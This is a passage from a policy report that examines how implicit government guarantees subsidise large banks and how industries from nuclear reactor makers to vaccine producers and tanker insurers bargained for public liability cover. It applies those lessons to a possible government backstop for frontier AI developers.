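| 0.1 percent | 6 basis points | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| 1 percent | 60 | 12 | 48 |
| 2 percent | 120 | 24 | 96 |
| 5 percent | 300 | 60 | 240 |

An unprotected bank that doubles its risk from 1 to 2 percent pays 60 basis points more for its borrowing, while a protected one pays only 12 more. An implicit guarantee therefore works like insurance that is free regardless of risk, so the riskiest bank gets the largest subsidy. IMF staff say the guarantee can also make trouble more likely. Lenders who expect a rescue have little reason to watch the bank, so it can borrow more and take bigger risks. Its shareholders and managers who hold stock options then earn more in good years.

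### Three ways to measure the saving

The simplest method compares the interest that large and small banks pay on their bonds. By this measure, systemically important banks (those whose failure could damage the whole financial system) paid an average of about 25 basis points less than other banks in advanced economies between 2003 and 2013. In the United States, however, they paid more for most of the period, and some bankers concluded that there was no subsidy.

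The last row of the table shows how a comparison can hide the subsidy. A protected bank with a 5 percent chance of trouble pays 60 basis points, the same as an unprotected bank with a 1 percent chance. Comparing the two would suggest a subsidy of zero, when the true figure is 240 basis points. The American comparison had some of this problem because the large banks carried more debt relative to their own funds. Their advantage appeared when IMF staff compared them only with banks that had borrowed to a similar degree. Differences in how long bonds run and how easily investors can sell them can also distort the comparison. And a large bank may borrow more cheaply for reasons unrelated to a rescue, such as being safer because it lends in many regions.

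A second method uses credit ratings. Agencies such as Fitch give a bank one rating for its own strength and another that allows for outside support. Researchers estimate the subsidy from how much less interest companies with the higher rating have historically paid than companies with the lower one. This deals with much of the problem of risk, but the agencies base their judgments partly on past rescues and change them slowly. They also disagree about how much support to expect. Moody's sharply reduced its allowance for government support of American banks in November 2013, so a study using its ratings could find a much smaller subsidy than one using Fitch's.

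The third method compares the price of a bank's credit default swaps with its share price. A credit default swap pays out if a borrower defaults, so its price should fall when investors expect a rescue. Shareholders usually lose their money even if the government saves the lenders, so the share price should reflect the chance of trouble but not the chance of a rescue. Researchers use share prices to calculate what the swap would cost if no rescue were possible, and treat the difference from its actual price as the value of the guarantee. Swap prices are available only for the largest banks, however, and they became unreliable in the crisis, when few people were trading. The method also understates the subsidy if shareholders expect to be saved too, as some were in 2008 and 2009.

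IMF staff preferred the last two methods. For 2013 they estimated that the guarantee saved systemically important banks the following amounts.

| Region | From swap and share prices | From credit ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Euro area | About 90 basis points | About 60 |
| Japan | About 60 | About 25 |
| United Kingdom | About 60 | About 20 |
| United States | About 15 | About 15 |

The two American figures agree, but converting them to dollars produces a wide range. For the country's largest international banks in 2011 and 2012, the swap method gives about $50 billion a year. The ratings method gives about $15 billion with a long-run estimate of how ratings affect interest rates and about $70 billion with a more recent one. The euro area's range runs from $90 billion to $300 billion, and its high end partly reflects the government debt crisis of those years. The calculation applies the saving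 to all of a bank's liabilities, including insured deposits that the government guarantees anyway, but leaves out off-balance-sheet commitments. These estimates are good evidence that the subsidy was large, but they are too imprecise to set a price for it.

Market prices moved with beliefs about rescues. The estimated subsidy for Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley rose after the government helped save their rival Bear Stearns in March 2008, then fell to zero in the month after it let Lehman Brothers collapse that September.

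In *How Much Did Banks Pay to Become Too-Big-To-Fail and to Become Systemically Important?* (2013), the economists Elijah Brewer and Julapa Jagtiani studied American bank mergers from 1991 to 2004. They found that buyers paid extra for deals that took them past a size commonly thought to make a bank too big to fail. For the eight mergers that created banks with over $100 billion in assets, they estimated the extra at $15 billion or more. Buyers might also overpay because they expect to cut costs or because their managers like running a bigger company, but the pattern suggests that banks valued the guarantee.

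### Whether the advantage outlived the crisis

Congress responded to the crisis with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which tightened regulation of large banks and gave officials a way to wind one down at its creditors' expense. Congress then asked its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), whether the largest banks still had an advantage. GAO's *Large Bank Holding Companies* (2014) used bond prices from 2006 to 2013 to compare a bank with $1 trillion in assets to one with $10 billion, holding risk and other characteristics equal. Because GAO was unsure how best to measure size, risk or how easily bonds traded, it tried 42 versions of the model for each year.

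In all 42 models, the larger bank borrowed more cheaply in 2008 and 2009, although the estimated gap for 2008 ranged from 17 to 630 basis points. For 2013, the larger bank paid more in 30 of the 42, but the results depended heavily on how the auditors defined size. When they used total assets, the larger bank paid between 23 and 59 basis points more. When they used only whether a bank had at least $50 billion in assets, it paid between 161 and 196 basis points less. Only ten of the 2013 estimates were statistically significant.

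The Treasury took the results as a sign that markets increasingly recognised that Dodd-Frank had ended too big to fail as a matter of law. GAO was more cautious because it had also tested what would happen if banks in 2013 were as risky as they had been in 2008, and most of the models then showed an advantage for the larger bank again. An expected rescue works like insurance, so it is worth more when banks are riskier. In the example above, a protected bank saves 48 basis points when its chance of trouble is 1 percent and fewer than 5 when it is 0.1 percent, even though lenders are just as sure of a rescue in both cases. A small saving in calm years therefore does not prove that investors have stopped believing in rescues.

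However, even at the same level of risk, the models showed an advantage for the larger bank less often for 2013 than for 2008, which suggests that investors' beliefs had changed somewhat. Several investors GAO interviewed thought the new procedure for winding down a bank was credible, while others doubted that officials would use it if several large firms failed at once.

American Action Forum's *Examining the GAO Report on Expectations of Government Support* (2014), testimony to the Senate, went further and called measuring the subsidy "an elusive quest", because so many other things affect borrowing costs. It also described the history of American rescues as erratic, with help going to large and small firms, both inside and outside finance. If rescues depend on the officials in charge and the mood at the time, a firm's size is an imperfect guide to its bargaining power.

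*The End of Market Discipline?* (Acharya, Anginer and Warburton, 2016) avoided some of these difficulties by measuring how much more lenders charged when a bank became riskier, not only how much banks paid. The 2016 version used American bonds traded from 1990 to 2012. When a middle-sized financial firm became safer by one standard deviation on the paper's measure, its spread fell by 105 basis points. For the largest tenth of financial firms, it fell by only 21. Outside finance, the equivalent falls were 56 basis points for middle-sized firms and 49 for the largest, so the pattern is unlikely to be a general advantage of big companies. Anginer (2014) told the Senate that the guarantee had saved large institutions about $30 billion a year on average over the same period, and more than $150 billion in 2009.

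The three economists at first found that Dodd-Frank had changed nothing. One of their tests compared bonds that a bank had issued during the crisis with an explicit government guarantee to similar bonds from the same bank without one. If the new law had persuaded investors that rescues were over, the guaranteed bonds should have become more valuable relative to the others. Instead, the value of the guarantee fell.

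Acharya, Anginer and Warburton later reached a different conclusion in *The End of Market Discipline?* (2022), which extended the data to 2020 and found that from 2012 onwards lenders responded to risk at large financial firms about as strongly as at small ones. This held even in the spring of 2020, when the pandemic led the government to intervene in credit markets. The earlier tests had covered at most twelve months around the passage of Dodd-Frank, but regulators took years to write the rules to implement it, and investors may have waited to see the rules before believing in them. *Bank rescues and bailout expectations* (2017), by Florian Hett and Alexander Schmidt, separately found that belief in rescues peaked after the interventions that followed Lehman's collapse and returned to its pre-crisis level once work on Dodd-Frank had begun.

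*The Decline of Too Big to Fail* (Berndt, Duffie and Zhu, 2025) gives the most direct recent estimate. It fits a model of how investors value a bank's shares and debt to six of the largest American banks, then works out what chance of a rescue would explain the prices. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the paper, *Still too big to fail?* (2025), investors before the crisis saw only about a 5 percent chance that the government would let such a bank's creditors take losses. That rose to about 10 percent after the crisis and later to as much as 20 percent. The model's average estimate of the chance of a rescue is still roughly 87 percent.

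Berndt and colleagues also estimate that these banks now pay about 170 percent more on their large-scale borrowing than they would have before the crisis at the same risk of insolvency. This is consistent with an 87 percent chance of rescue, because lenders charge for the chance that the bank is not rescued. If that chance rises from 5 percent to 13 percent, their expected loss becomes 2.6 times as large, an increase of 160 percent. Borrowing costs can therefore rise sharply while most of the guarantee survives.

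*Bailout Expectations, Default Risk and the Dynamics of Bank Credit Spreads* (Falasconi, 2025) estimates how much of the rise in banks' credit spreads came from lower expectations of a government rescue. Spreads stayed high after 2010 even though option prices implied that banks had become less likely to default, so lenders must have expected to lose more in a default. In Falasconi's model, large American banks paid spreads 34 basis points higher after 2010 than before 2008. A lower chance of rescue added 28 basis points and weaker business prospects added 18, while stricter capital rules took away 12. The paper is new and the split depends on a detailed model of the economy, so the direction is more reliable than the exact numbers. Falasconi also finds that banks demanded more compensation for holding risky assets, and that about half of the increase came from weaker belief in rescues. If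 that is right, charging for a guarantee, or just making it less certain, changes how much risk firms take.

Some of the change may not last. Falasconi estimates that creditors expected to lose about 10 percent of their money in a default before the crisis and roughly 40 percent in 2007 to 2009. The figure was still near 30 percent for much of the 2010s but had fallen to around 20 percent by 2020. Prices also reflect only what investors expect officials to do, and officials may decide differently in a crisis.

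### What banks have paid for deposit insurance

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US government agency, insures bank deposits and repays depositors of a failed bank up to a limit, now $250,000 for each person at each bank. Banks pay published premiums into a fund that covers the losses. From 1935 the FDIC charged every bank a flat premium of a twelfth of 1 percent of its deposits, and from 1950 it often refunded part of that.

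The flat rate lasted almost sixty years. After a wave of bank failures in the 1980s exhausted the fund, Congress passed a law in 1991 requiring premiums that reflected risk. The FDIC began charging them in 1993, with the safest banks paying 23 basis points and the riskiest 31. The eight-point gap was small compared with the difference in risk, but it established the principle that riskier banks should pay more.

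By 1996 the deposit insurance fund had grown past its target of $1.25 for every $100 of insured deposits, and a law passed that year barred the FDIC from charging well-run, well-capitalised banks while the fund stayed above that target. For about ten years more than nine in ten banks paid nothing. New banks joined without contributing, and large brokerage firms moved billions of dollars of customers' cash into insured accounts at banks they owned, also without paying. A reform signed in early 2006 let the FDIC charge every bank again, but the new rates began in 2007, too late to add much to the fund before the crisis. By the end of 2009 the fund was about $21 billion in deficit, and the FDIC had to make banks pay three years of premiums in advance.

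The free decade fits the prediction that a guaranteed industry will obtain lenient terms, but it is poor evidence that a few indispensable firms can extract them. Most of the thousands of banks that benefited were small, and none of these could have threatened the government on its own. The banks argued that the fund was full and the money would be better used for lending. An AI backstop could become free in the same way, without any threat from a developer.

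After the crisis, large banks had to pay a larger share of the cost of deposit insurance. Until 2011, a bank paid premiums on its domestic deposits. Big banks raise much of their money in other ways, such as by selling bonds, so they paid little relative to their size. Dodd-Frank required the FDIC to charge instead on a bank's total assets minus its capital, which moved part of the cost from small banks to large ones. The law also raised the minimum size of the deposit insurance fund and required banks with at least $10 billion in assets to pay for the increase, which the FDIC collected through a surcharge between 2016 and 2018.

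If being indispensable were enough to secure good terms, these changes should have gone the other way. One explanation is that small banks also have leverage, because nearly every congressional district has community banks and few politicians after 2008 wanted to defend Wall Street against them. Another is that no large bank could refuse to pay, because a bank that takes deposits from the public can hardly operate without the insurance. In bargaining terms, the law had left the banks with almost no fallback.

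Those premiums, however, pay only for cover on insured deposits. The implicit guarantee that economists have tried to measure benefits depositors with balances above the insurance limit and creditors who have no insurance. The largest banks could therefore pay more for deposit insurance and still receive the implicit guarantee free.

### Silicon Valley Bank, March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank, which was not one of the largest banks, was the clearest recent test of a promise to let creditors lose money. It had about $209 billion in assets. Technology companies and their investors held most of its deposits, and over 90 percent of deposits were above the insurance limit. In 2015 its chief executive argued to the Senate for lighter rules, which Congress adopted in 2018, by saying that banks like his did not present systemic risks.

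On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank. The FDIC took over the bank the next morning and announced that uninsured depositors would get an initial payment and a certificate for the rest, whose value would depend on how much the bank's assets sold for. Since 1991 the law has required the FDIC to choose the cheapest way of dealing with a failed bank, which normally means leaving uninsured depositors with part of the loss.

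The arrangement lasted two days. On Sunday 12 March the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC used the 1991 law's exception for threats to the whole financial system to protect every depositor at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank in New York, which regulators closed that evening. They feared that companies would pull their money out of other medium-sized banks on Monday. The two banks' shareholders and some of their bondholders lost their money. But depositors with millions in an account received free insurance they had no right to expect, which was a clear case of time inconsistency.

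The exception was a well-designed obstacle. It required the agreement of two-thirds of the FDIC's board, two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board, and then the Treasury secretary, who had to consult the president. All of them agreed within a weekend. Requiring several signatures may prevent favours to a single firm in ordinary times, but it does little when every signatory fears the same panic. The case also undermines the idea that a government can identify its indispensable firms in advance and regulate only those, since this bank had won lighter supervision on the ground that it was not indispensable.

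The government did recover the money, because the 1991 law obliges the FDIC to charge banks for any loss caused by the exception. In November 2023 the FDIC estimated the cost of protecting the uninsured depositors at $16.3 billion. It decided to collect this over two years by charging each bank in proportion to its uninsured deposits above $5 billion. About 114 banking groups would have to pay. Groups with more than $50 billion in assets would bear over 95 percent of the cost, and banks with under $5 billion in assets would owe nothing.

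The FDIC reasoned that banks with large uninsured deposits had gained most from calming the panic. That is a fair way to divide the bill, though the careful banks had no say in the risks that created it. The sum is about the same as the IMF's lowest estimate of what the implicit guarantee had been worth to America's largest banks in a single year, 2011 or 2012. Large banks paid for one rescue after it happened, but they still pay no regular premium for the expectation of another.

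### Bargaining over capital

A government that cannot charge for an implicit guarantee can require banks to hold more capital, which is shareholders' money that absorbs losses before anyone else's. Capital works much like a retention, because the more a bank has, the larger a loss must be before the bank needs a rescue, and the less the guarantee is worth.

In July 2023, four months after the failures, US regulators proposed to raise the capital requirements of banks with over $100 billion in assets by about 16 percent overall, and by about 19 percent for the eight largest. The rules would have completed an international agreement known as Basel III. The banks' trade associations bought television advertisements opposing them, warned that mortgages and small-business loans would cost more, and prepared to sue. The banks also had allies outside the industry, including housing groups worried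 about mortgages for poorer buyers. In March 2024 the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, told Congress to expect broad and material changes to the proposal.

That September Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's head of bank supervision, outlined a revision that would raise capital requirements for the largest banks by 9 percent, less than half the original figure. Regulators never formally issued it. Barr gave up the post in February 2025, and his successor, Michelle Bowman, who had opposed the 2023 proposal, began work on a replacement, which she planned to publish early in 2026. Regulators also relaxed a separate capital requirement for the largest banks, based on total assets regardless of risk. They completed that rule in November 2025, and the FDIC estimated that it cut the capital required at those banks' main subsidiaries by about $213 billion, though separate limits on the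 parent companies would keep most of that money inside the groups.

The banks therefore got better terms than regulators had first offered, on an issue that few voters follow. This is some support for the idea that indispensable firms can bargain for lenient terms. But nobody threatened to stop lending altogether, and the banks needed a change of government as well as a good campaign. Some of their objections may also have been right, since too high a requirement can push lending to companies that regulators do not supervise. The episode is better evidence that a few well-organised firms can get a complicated rule weakened than that they could win concessions by refusing to do business.

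Time also helped the large banks. In March 2023 depositors were frightened, and the government could impose a $16.3 billion charge on these banks with little resistance. Two years later the fear had faded and the banks had the advantage in negotiations. A government that wants strict conditions on an industry it guarantees has the best chance of getting them into law before it gives the guarantee or soon after a scare.

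### From banks to AI developers

As with large banks, if lenders come to believe that the government would not let a frontier developer fail, they will charge it less for money to build data centres, whether or not Congress has passed any backstop. Shareholders would also value this expectation if they thought a rescue would spare them. The government would then be giving the developer a benefit before negotiations began, without getting anything in return.

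The benefit to an AI developer would also be harder to measure. The studies of banks rely on decades of bond prices, liquid markets in default swaps, and credit ratings that separate a bank's own strength from outside support. Few of these exist for the leading developers, and their borrowing costs could fall for many other reasons, such as rising sales. Even a perfect measurement would capture only part of the problem because, as GAO pointed out, bond prices reflect the risk to a bank's investors and not necessarily the harm its failure would do to other people. The difference could be much larger for an AI developer, whose worst accidents might injure people who had never lent it money or bought its products.

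The reasons for rescuing a bank apply less well to an AI developer. A healthy bank can fail in a day if enough depositors panic and withdraw their money, and because banks owe one another large sums, one failure can bring down others. An AI developer has no depositors, and one that runs short of cash will usually have weeks or months to find a buyer. A government should therefore find it easier to hold out against a developer than against a bank. The exceptions would be a developer whose service many other organisations could not replace quickly, or one that had borrowed so much for data centres that its failure would put its lenders in trouble too, which would be close to the banking problem.

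The other large difference between banks and AI developers is supervision. The FDIC can vary its premiums with risk because government examiners inspect and rate banks and can compare them with thousands of past failures. No authority inspects frontier developers in the same way, and nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes, so pressure for a single rate would come from uncertainty about each developer's risk as well as from lobbying. Even with far better data, the FDIC charged a flat rate for almost sixty years.

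The 2023 assessment would be especially hard to copy for AI developers. The FDIC could charge more than a hundred surviving banks for the cost of two failures, and none of them could avoid the charge without giving up its business. If one of five frontier developers caused a disaster, only four would be left to charge, and the government might need all of them.

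## Case histories: indispensable suppliers that asked governments for cover

Large banks rarely had to ask for their guarantee, because investors took it for granted. Other industries have asked openly, telling a government that something it wanted, such as a vaccine or a new kind of power station, would not arrive unless the public took on the worst potential losses. Governments agreed in six of the seven cases below. In the seventh, which concerned oil tankers, the US government refused and the ships kept coming.

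### The reactor makers and the 1957 nuclear law

In the mid-1950s only a few American companies could build nuclear power reactors, with General Electric and Westinghouse in the lead. Congress wanted them to start building. It had ended the government's monopoly over nuclear technology in 1954, and Democrats warned that the country was falling behind Britain and the Soviet Union. The industry was also used to government protection, which the Department of Energy (2021) traces to contracts for the wartime atomic bomb project.

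General Electric raised the subject first, in 1954, when Francis McCune, who ran its nuclear business, told Congress that a major accident could cost more than any contractor or insurer owned. In March 1957 he testified that work on the Dresden power station in Illinois would stop if Congress did not pass a liability law that session. According to a history by George Mazuzan and Samuel Walker, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has made public, a congressman asked whether General Electric would leave the field. McCune answered that without protection there would be no market, so nobody would stay in it. Multinational Monitor (1986), a magazine critical of large corporations, gives a blunter version, in which General Electric would "categorically" withdraw and Westinghouse would not build even a test reactor.

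The companies had sounded more relaxed earlier. In 1955 Westinghouse and three utilities told the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, that they could wait for further study. One of them, Consolidated Edison of New York, said that a lack of insurance would not hold up its reactor. In January 1956 a panel advising Congress found that the problem could not delay any substantial private project for at least two or three years. In early March two congressmen introduced bills to protect the industry. Later that month Consolidated Edison said it would build its reactor but would not load the fuel until the insurance problem was solved, and other utilities said they would not begin construction until then.

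They may have been bluffing, or they may have learned by 1956 how little insurance they could buy. The bill's failure that summer, for unrelated political reasons, partly tested the threat. Industry representatives assured the commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, that the delay would not impede their programmes, and companies kept investing. Strauss told Republican leaders that the companies did so because they were confident the bill would pass the following year.

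The government could also have built several types of reactor itself, as Senator Albert Gore and Representative Chet Holifield proposed. The Senate passed their bill by 49 votes to 40, but the House sent it back to committee by 203 to 191, and President Eisenhower said he would have vetoed it. The administration therefore depended on private reactor makers partly by choice.

The Price-Anderson Act of September 1957 gave the industry most of what it wanted. Insurers had formed pools that could offer about $60 million for each reactor, four times the most they had ever made available to another industry. The government promised up to $500 million more, and the law limited the companies' total liability to the sum of the two. James Ramey, a congressional aide, suggested the $500 million figure as the midpoint between zero and a billion, and Senator Clinton Anderson thought that Congress would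 balk at a blank cheque. A study for the commission that spring estimated that the worst accident it considered would cause about $7 billion in property damage, more than twelve times the limit.

The commission's staff did not want to charge for the promise. They argued that nobody could estimate the risk well enough to price it, and proposed a nominal $100 per reactor for paperwork. The Bureau of the Budget, which reviewed legislation for the president, objected that free cover would be a subsidy and would set a precedent. The law eventually set a fee of $30 a year for each thousand kilowatts of a reactor's heat output. By the commission's rule of thumb for converting electrical to thermal power, that came to about $24,000 a year for Dresden.

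Whether the $24,000 fee was lenient depends on whose estimate of the risk one accepts. Private insurers charged a power reactor at least $1,000 a year for each extra million dollars of cover. At that rate, $500 million of cover would have cost $500,000 a year, about twenty times the government's fee. But the most pessimistic expert in the commission's accident study put each reactor's chance of a major radiation release at one in 100,000 a year, which makes the expected payout at most $5,000 a year, a fifth of the fee. The study warned that such numbers had "no demonstrable basis in fact". The insurers, for their part, were charging extra because they didn't know the risk, since they promised to return much of the money after ten years without large losses.

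The evidence that the price was flat is better. The insurers set a separate premium for each reactor according to its type, use, size, location and containment, and quoted $250,000 a year for Dresden. The government's fee depended only on size, so an operator paid no less for a safer design or a remote site. No company seems to have asked for a flat fee. Officials thought the risk was impossible to calculate, so they based the fee on size, which was the easiest thing to measure.

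The government did obtain some safety conditions. Anderson used the bill to give an independent committee of reactor experts a permanent legal role, make its reports public, and require a public hearing on each reactor. The commission disliked all three changes, which constrained it at least as much as the companies, but accepted them to get the indemnity. General Electric and the insurers supported the committee, which suggests that the conditions were only a small burden on them.

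Private insurers gradually took over more of the risk. By the 1970s, according to a memorandum in the Ford Presidential Library, they covered $125 million and the government $435 million, so the total was still $560 million. Congress then added the industry's collective layer, which replaced the government's layer for commercial power stations. EBSCO puts the two private layers at a combined total of roughly $15.5 billion, somewhat more than Trout and colleagues do. Congress first passed the law for ten years but has kept renewing it. When GAO recommended an extension decades later, one of its reasons was that the industry would still not accept the risk without protection, a claim Congress had never fully tested in the 1950s.

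### Swine flu vaccine, 1976

In early 1976 soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, caught a strain of swine flu that scientists feared might resemble the deadly 1918 strain. President Gerald Ford announced that the government would vaccinate the whole population. Four companies, Merck, Merrell, Parke-Davis and Wyeth, were to make about 200 million doses, and officials hoped to start vaccinating in the summer.

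The manufacturers had worried about lawsuits for years. In 1974 an appeals court upheld a $200,000 award against Wyeth to a baby who had caught polio after vaccination, because the company had not given an adequate warning. Experts had testified that the vaccine was not the cause. The government's lawyers thought they could solve the problem by promising in the supply contracts that officials would issue the warnings. But Neustadt and Fineberg's *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978) explains that the insurers expected 200 million injections to bring a flood of claims, and that they would have to pay lawyers to fight even the baseless ones.

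Merck's insurer told it on 8 April that cover was not feasible "at virtually any price". On 24 May Merrell broke off negotiations and demanded that the government indemnify it for everything except its own negligence. A month later the insurance industry's Washington representative told health officials that all four manufacturers would lose their cover for the vaccine on 30 June. The manufacturers refused to carry the risk themselves, even for a few weeks. They put off bottling the bulk vaccine, which ended any hope of starting vaccinations in July or August.

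Merrell was the smallest of the four companies, with a quarter of the planned doses. When its lawyer walked out, the health department's deputy counsel asked whether the programme could manage without it and was told it could not. The four companies made the same product, but the government needed them all because the president had promised everyone a dose. Merrell could hold up the plan alone, and the others followed its lead.

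Congress gave way in August, and Ford signed the bill on the 12th. Under the new law, anyone who claimed an injury from the vaccine had to sue the US government instead of the manufacturer, though the government could recover its money from a negligent manufacturer. The National Academies later observed that the law functioned like an insurance policy, although it was not one. The companies paid no premium. The cover was partly compensation for a contract that was not very profitable, because they had agreed to supply the vaccine on modest terms.

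The epidemic never came, and the government stopped the injections that December after reports linked them to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. By December 1979 people had filed 3,813 claims for a total of $3.4 billion, according to *The DES Cases and the Problem of Proving Causation*. Officials had paid $3.7 million on 118 of them and denied 1,580. Claimants had also filed 912 lawsuits. These figures are interim, as payments continued for years. They suggest that the insurers were right to expect a lot of legal work, though they had imagined millions of claims.

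The insurers were probably not bargaining. They stood to earn little from the vaccine, and one company president told Neustadt and Fineberg that the government could take the risk but his firm could not. The manufacturers' position is harder to judge. They had wanted relief from lawsuits since before the outbreak, and some federal vaccine officials, who feared losing their suppliers, agreed with them. A lawyer in the department had blocked earlier proposals because companies had been leaving the vaccine business for other reasons, and he saw no proof that liability would drive out the rest.

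The department's mistakes weakened its position. It announced the programme before settling who would bear the legal risk, assumed that the companies could hardly stop work during a national campaign, and did not speak directly to the insurers before June. Theodore Cooper, the official in charge of health policy, told Neustadt and Fineberg that he would start those conversations early if he had it to do again.

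### Covid-19 vaccines

By 2020 the United States no longer had to strike this bargain during an emergency. A December 2005 law lets the health secretary issue a declaration that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products from lawsuits over the losses they cause. The Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic Flu and Medical Biodefense Countermeasure Liability Limitation* (2008) lists one exception, for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. According to Law360's *A New Way Forward For COVID Vaccine Lawsuit Immunity*, the protection for Covid-19 vaccines took effect on 4 February 2020, months before anyone knew whether a vaccine would work. Manufacturers received it without having to make threats or pay a premium.

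Under this arrangement, no supplier can delay a vaccine during a pandemic to win better terms. But the government granted the protection in advance to companies it had not yet chosen, and people who believe a vaccine injured them have little chance in court. Maglio (2026), whose law firm represents such people, argues that they should have access to the older compensation fund for childhood vaccines.

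Governments without such a law had to negotiate during the pandemic. Pfizer was one of a few companies with an approved vaccine in early 2021, and most countries could not make their own. In February 2021 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that Pfizer had asked Argentina and Brazil to put up state assets as security for future legal costs, and that officials in one Latin American country understood this to include embassy buildings and military bases. The Bureau also reported that Pfizer wanted Argentina to protect it against claims arising from Pfizer's own negligence. These accounts came from officials on one side of the talks, some of them unnamed.

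Both countries eventually changed their laws and bought the vaccine. Brazil signed in March 2021, after its legislature allowed the state to assume the liability. Argentina held out until July, using Russian and Chinese vaccines in the meantime. Having other suppliers let it wait, but it still conceded on the wording about negligence.

### Childhood vaccines, airlines and rockets

In three other cases, the suppliers accepted conditions, a price or an expiry date for government cover, so their later history shows how such terms change after the first deal.

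#### Childhood vaccines

By the mid-1980s, lawsuits had driven most American makers of the whooping cough vaccine out of the market, and doctors faced shortages. The remaining companies could credibly say they might leave too. In 1986 Congress created a fund that pays injured children without proof that anyone was at fault, and families must apply to it before they can sue a manufacturer. Specialised judges decide the cases. A tax on each dose pays for the awards, so the cost falls on whoever buys vaccines, including the government. From 2015 to 2020 the fund paid an average of $216 million a year to about 615 people, according to official figures in Carrier Management (2020). Maglio puts the total number of people compensated since the scheme began at 12,588.

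The tax was originally higher for riskier vaccines. Congress charged $4.56 a dose for the combined diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine, which produced the most claims, $4.44 for measles, mumps and rubella, and 29 cents for polio. In 1997 it replaced these rates with a flat 75 cents for each disease a vaccine prevents. This cut the tax on the two combined vaccines by about half, to $2.25, and more than doubled the tax on polio vaccine, to 75 cents.

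Pressure from manufacturers is one possible explanation, but there are simpler ones. By 1997 the fund held far more money than it was paying out, so the lower rates did not endanger it. The same law added newer vaccines to the scheme, including those for chickenpox and hepatitis B, and nobody had years of injury claims on which to base a separate rate for each. The tax had never given manufacturers much incentive to make safer vaccines, because Congress set one rate for each type of vaccine, not for each manufacturer.

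#### Airlines

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers gave the world's airlines a week's notice that they were cancelling cover for damage on the ground from war and terrorism, then offered to restore it only up to $50 million. Airlines could not fly without more, because their lenders and the owners of their leased aircraft required it. Congress passed a law within eleven days of the attacks, without any airline needing to make a threat, and the Federal Aviation Administration sold airlines the missing cover for less than private insurers were asking. The government separately took shares in some airlines in return for loan guarantees.

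The private market recovered within a few years, but the American programme lasted until December 2014 because Congress kept extending it and airlines had no reason to give up cheaper insurance. European governments had sold similar cover after the attacks but withdrew it in 2002. Their airlines went back to private insurers and kept flying. This suggests that for most of its life the American programme survived because it was a good deal for airlines, not because they needed it to fly.

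#### Rockets

The American launch scheme dates from 1988. After the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, the government wanted commercial satellites to travel on private rockets, which three companies were ready to supply. The French government had promised to cover large accident claims against their main European rival, Arianespace, so the American companies could argue that customers would go abroad. Congress required each company to insure itself against the largest loss that officials thought reasonably likely, up to $500 million. The government, which charges nothing for its cover, would then pay the next $1.5 billion, adjusted for inflation, if Congress voted the money.

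Congress set the promise to expire after five years and has repeatedly extended it, although the industry has changed a great deal since then. Launches that could do more damage require more private insurance, and the free government cover above that insurance is probably worth very little for most launches. But because Congress keeps extending the expiry date, it puts little pressure on the companies to accept a premium.

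### Oil tankers and the threat that failed

In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground and spilled millions of gallons of crude oil off Alaska. Congress responded with the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which made shipowners liable for much larger sums than before. To enter American waters, a ship would need a certificate showing that somebody could pay for a spill up to the legal limit. An owner could rely on its own assets, but most used a guarantor. Victims and the government could claim directly from the guarantor, which could not use the owner's breach of its policy as a reason to refuse payment.

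Almost all ocean-going ships bought their pollution cover from a few mutual insurers owned by the shipowners, called protection and indemnity clubs. The US Coast Guard, which had to write the rules, said the clubs had "a virtual monopoly" on inexpensive pollution cover. The government needed the clubs because the country imported much of its oil and many other goods by sea.

The clubs said that they would not act as guarantors under any circumstances. They argued that American courts would ignore the legal limit and hold them liable for unlimited sums. Shipowners concluded that no vessel could get a certificate, so neither oil nor other cargo would move, and the American and world economies would suffer. The clubs had accepted direct claims for years under an international treaty, but the treaty's limits on owners' liability were lower and almost impossible to break. Many in the industry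 wanted the United States to join the treaty. In *Financial Responsibility for Water Pollution (Vessels)* (1994), the Coast Guard complained that the rule had suffered from this wider opposition to the 1990 law.

The Coast Guard proposed its rule in September 1991 and received over 300 letters. It published an economic analysis in 1993 and received some 60 more. It estimated that the certificates would cost about $450 million a year in the worst case. On 1 July 1994 it adopted the rule anyway, with technical changes meant to reassure guarantors that their liability was limited. It rejected proposals to count membership of a club as proof of ability to pay, because that would not have guaranteed victims prompt compensation. It also concluded from the letters that if the clubs refused to provide guarantees, commercial insurers and bond companies would do so.

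This was still a gamble. The Coast Guard gave tankers until 28 December 1994, oil barges until July 1995, and most other ships until their old certificates expired. In September, Marine Link's *Tanker Escorts, COFRs Fill OPA 90 Agenda* reported that the industry hotly disputed the Coast Guard's forecast of no severe disruption. Neither of the two replacement schemes the Coast Guard had cited, Shoreline and First Line, had approval yet. When Maritime Reporter (1994) went to press for its December issue, neither had issued a certificate, American ships held most of the existing certificates, and the Coast Guard was under heavy pressure to postpone the deadline. In mid-December a third scheme, OPAClub, merged into Shoreline. Garfield (1994), in *Letters of credit sunk OPAClub*, blamed shipowners who could not or would not set aside the large sums its bank guarantees required.

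The Coast Guard did not move the deadline. MEES's *Insurance Plans In Place As US Coast Guard COFR Deadline Approaches* (1994) noted that by the last week of December even the loudest opponents were playing down the chance of disruption. Tankers kept entering American ports, as the Oil & Gas Journal's *U.S. Gambling with Oil Supply*, an editorial that called the law a "legislative spasm", had conceded they would.

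The owners paid for their certificates at private rates that varied with risk. First Line charged tankers carrying heavier oils 50 cents a year per ton of the ship's size, plus 25 to 40 cents per ton for each voyage, depending on the ship's age. A 100,000-ton tanker making six voyages a year would have paid between $200,000 and $290,000. In June 1996 Daniel Sheehan of the Coast Guard told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that the whole programme was costing about $70 million a year, less than a sixth of the worst-case estimate. He also said inspectors were seeing better-maintained ships, although the larger liabilities in the same law would have encouraged that too.

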